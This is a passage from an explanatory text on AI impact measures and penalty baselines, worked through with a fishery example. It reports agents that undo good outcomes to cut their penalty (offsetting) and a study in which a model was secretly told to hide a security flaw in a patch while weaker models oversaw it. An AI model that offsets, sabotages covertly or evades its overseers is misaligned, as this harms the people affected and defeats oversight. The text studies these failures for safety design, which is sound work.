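| Build patterns | 28% | slightly higher |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Build patterns near spawners | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove patterns | about 75% | about the same |

The method reduced damage in every task without any information about green cells. But it did unexpectedly poorly with four or eight auxiliary goals, and Turner and colleagues could not explain why. When they raised the penalty weight far enough, the agent stopped moving.

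### A catch of 100 and a catch of 120

A single careless step can destroy a pattern in SafeLife, whereas a fishery usually declines through many catches that each do little harm. The table shows how each baseline treats two fleets at the start of year ten. The fleets started with 500 tonnes of fish, and the deviation here is the number of tonnes by which the stock falls short of the baseline.

| Baseline | Shortfall with catches of 100 | Shortfall with catches of 120 |
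|---|---|---|
| Starting state (500 tonnes) | 0 | 220 |
| No fishing since the start (985 tonnes) | 485 | 705 |
| No fishing in the latest year | 100 | 120 |

Only the starting-state baseline clearly separates the two fleets. But if the stock had started at a depleted 300 tonnes, an agent penalised for changes in either direction would catch the 84 tonnes of regrowth every year to keep it there. A measure that penalised only losses would allow the stock to recover, but it still wouldn't penalise the agent for keeping it at 300 tonnes. Either version would also give the agent a reason to drive away seals that eat the fish.

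If an impact measure compares the stock with what it would have been in a sea that was never fished, it penalises the sustainable fleet for ever, because an unfished stock would have grown to nearly 1,000 tonnes. This comparison could also lead to offsetting. Suppose an agent is rewarded for curing a disease that would have wiped out the fish. If the measure counts every change, the surviving fish count as a deviation from what would have happened without the agent, so once it has its reward, it has a reason to get rid of them to reduce its penalty.

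The stepwise baseline avoids these problems but hardly distinguishes between the fleets. Catching nothing for a year would leave 600 tonnes, while catching 100 tonnes leaves 500 and catching 120 leaves 480. The penalty therefore depends on the whole catch, even though only the last 20 tonnes of the larger catch exceed regrowth. A depletion penalty like the one described earlier would apply only to those 20 tonnes.

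If the agent's reward is also its catch, a stepwise penalty in tonnes works like the fixed multiplier in the section on budgets. A weight below 1 leaves the best policy unchanged and a weight above 1 stops the fishing altogether, so no weight makes the agent choose 100 tonnes over 120 to protect the stock. The sustainable fleet incurs a larger total penalty in the long run, because its total catch eventually exceeds the other fleet's.

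Relative reachability has a similar weakness. Without discounting, the penalty is zero for a catch of either 100 or 120 tonnes, because the stock can still reach any level below 1,000 tonnes if the fleet stops fishing. The agent incurs a penalty only when it is about to take the last fish. Even with a heavy weight on the penalty, it could therefore catch 120 tonnes a year for thirteen years, then leave a single tonne in the sea. With a yearly discount factor of 0.95 and no limit on catches, the penalty is 0.017 for a catch of 100 tonnes and 0.021 for one of 120, again roughly in proportion to the catch.

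Simulating later inaction doesn't help either. After eight more years without fishing, the stock would be 985 tonnes if the agent had caught nothing this year, 975 if it had caught 100 and 973 if it had caught 120. Each catch looks nearly harmless because the simulation assumes that the agent will then stop, but the fleet goes on fishing. The next year's baseline starts from the smaller stock, so the earlier loss no longer counts.

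### Dependence on the auxiliary goals

Attainable utility preservation can do better if its goals happen to involve the fish. The table gives the stepwise penalty, before scaling, for four possible goals, using a discount factor of 0.95 per year. Reaching a stock level earns a one-time reward of 1.

| Auxiliary goal | Penalty for a catch of 100 | Penalty for a catch of 120 |
|---|---|---|
| Catch as much as possible in later years | 96 | 116 |
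| Bring the stock up to 800 tonnes | 0.043 | 0.043 |
| Bring the stock down to 300 tonnes | 0 | 0 |
| Keep the boats in good repair | 0 | 0 |

The second goal concerns something that matters, because the seabirds from the second section need 800 tonnes. But it can't be used to distinguish the two catches, since both delay the recovery to 800 tonnes by one year.

The goal of later catch is different because its penalty per tonne rises as the stock falls. With a weight of 0.95 and no scaling, an agent that looks only one year ahead leaves 434 tonnes in the water, the same amount as an agent with a discount factor of 0.95. The penalty then works as a value placed on the remaining fish. But a designer who chose this goal on purpose would already have thought of the stock.

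Scaling can also help. If the only auxiliary goal is to have as many fish as possible next year, the scaled penalty is λ times the share of the fish that the agent takes. For the 120-tonne fleet, that share rises from 20 per cent in the first year to 65 per cent in the thirteenth. With λ set to 500, a one-year agent with a 120-tonne fleet stops fishing whenever the stock falls below about 404 tonnes, which keeps the stock between 380 and 500 tonnes. With no limit on its catch, the same agent would take all 600 tonnes at once. If only one of thirty equally valuable goals involved fish, λ would have to be thirty times as large to have the same effect.

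The argument for using arbitrary goals is that their values tend to rise and fall together. This is plausible if the sea is emptied, since no goal that needs fish can then be achieved, but much less plausible for a gradual decline, since most goals can still be achieved with 20 tonnes less fish.

### Adjusting the penalty from experience

Choosing the weight is difficult even with good goals. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, propose learning it while the agent works. They replace the auxiliary goals with overseers, which can be weaker language models or any other source of scores. The penalty is the total difference between the overseers' scores for an action and their scores for a safe default, such as doing nothing. The agent picks the action with the highest usefulness minus weight × penalty. After each step, the method adjusts the weight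 by essentially the same rule as the multiplier in the section on budgets, with the loss in place of the average cost and a target loss in place of the budget. The loss is 1 if the action did harm and 0 if it did not, or something in between. Overman and Bayati prove that

average loss ≤ target + ((safe weight − initial weight) / step size + 1) / number of steps

The safe weight is high enough that the agent always chooses the default. The bound holds for any sequence of situations, even one that an adversary picks. The proof assumes that someone observes the loss after each step, that the default never causes loss, and that the overseers score every other action at least slightly differently from the default.

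In the main experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each of 300 real software problems, and the quickest patch was the default. About half the time, the researchers secretly told it to hide a security flaw in the most thorough patch. Ten instances of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored each patch after seeing only four random files from the project.

| Method | Flawed patches chosen | Problems solved |
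|---|---|---|
| Always the default | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| No penalty | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method kept close to its targets, but with a target of 5 per cent it solved only half as many problems as the agent without a penalty. In two text-based adventure games, ethical violation rates were 10.9 and 8.2 per cent with a target of 10 per cent, compared with 21.5 and 30 per cent without a penalty.

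Overman and Bayati also compared their adjustable-weight method with attainable utility preservation at a fixed weight, on a grid where an agent harmed animals by entering their cells. The animals were plentiful in summer and scarce in winter. When both methods harmed animals in about 22.5 per cent of steps, the adjustable-weight method earned a total reward of 70 and the fixed-weight method earned 62. The loss recorded only whether a step harmed any animals, regardless of how many were left.

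A limit on how often harm occurs does not suit a stock that can die out. Suppose an overseer counts the fish, and the fishing agent has a loss of 1 in any year when its catch exceeds regrowth. With a target of 5 per cent, a step size of 0.1, an initial weight of 0 and a safe weight of 1, the bound allows eleven years of overfishing in the first fourteen. An agent with 120-tonne boats would overfish in all eleven and leave 194 tonnes. It would then close the fishery for ten years, and after that fish one year in twenty, averaging 6 tonnes a year. With unlimited boats, it would take every fish in the first year and still meet the target in the long run.

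Defining the loss as a stock below 400 tonnes would break an assumption of the proof, because after overfishing the stock can stay below that level for years even if the agent always chooses the default. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their method is less suitable for extremely rare catastrophes. Their method also needs someone to observe the harm, so in the fishery someone would have to know about the fish and count them.

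### Impact measures and stock constraints compared

| | Constraint on a named stock | General impact measure |
|---|---|---|
| Designers must choose | The stock and its floor | The baseline, the penalty weight and the auxiliary goals or states |
| The agent must model | How the stock responds to use | What would happen without its action, and what it could achieve afterwards |
| Someone must measure | The stock | Every part of the world that the goals or states depend on |
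| Useful work lost | Use that would breach the floor | Some of any work that changes the world |
| Likely failures | Damage to stocks nobody named | Slow losses, and harm that inaction would also cause |

An impact measure still requires information about the world. If the agent's model of the sea contains no fish, none of its auxiliary goals can depend on them, and the penalty doesn't account for their decline. A constraint on specific stocks requires information about far fewer things, but someone has to choose the right stocks.

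The stepwise baseline can fail to penalize harm that inaction would also cause. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road. The car would crash if the agent driving it did nothing, so the agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. Similarly, an agent that runs the air pumps of a fish farm might get no penalty for poisoning the fish, because they would die if the agent stopped working. A floor on the number of fish would register the loss whether the agent poisoned the fish or stopped the pumps.

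Krakovna and colleagues suggest a better default than doing nothing, such as following the road when driving. In the fishery, the default could be to catch exactly the year's regrowth of 100 tonnes. A catch of 100 tonnes would then have no penalty, and a catch of 120 would be penalized for the extra 20. If the measure ignores gains, the agent can also let the stock grow without penalty. This default solves the stepwise measure's problem, but designers can write it only if they know about the fish and how fast they regrow.

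Penalties on named harms can also reduce useful work. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studied language-model agents that do each other favours, some of which harm a team that isn't present. A penalty for that harm reduced it from 43.9 to 24.1 per cent of the risky favours, but it also reduced the share of all favours granted from 77.5 to 70.5 per cent. An impact measure also penalises harmless changes. If fishing costs 0.2 per tonne, a stepwise penalty with a weight above 0.8 stops all fishing, even when the stock could easily replace the catch.

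The two methods work best together because they miss different things. Designers can set a floor on the fish population and leave the fish out of the impact measure, so that a high penalty weight doesn't stop sustainable fishing. The measure can then cover the rest of the sea. If dredging would destroy a reef that nobody listed, the floor on fish can't detect this, but an impact measure can, because losing the reef would close off many possible futures at once. The agent could treat a large penalty as a reason to ask before it acts, and the designers could add the reef to their list of named stocks.

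The combination can still fail to protect stocks that nobody has named and that shrink a little at a time. A recommendation service that loses a little of its users' trust every day could stay within both limits. To catch such losses, designers can compare the world with its starting state every few years and investigate any large change, without making that comparison part of the agent's reward. The agent would then have no incentive to resist natural changes, and people could decide which changes they wanted.
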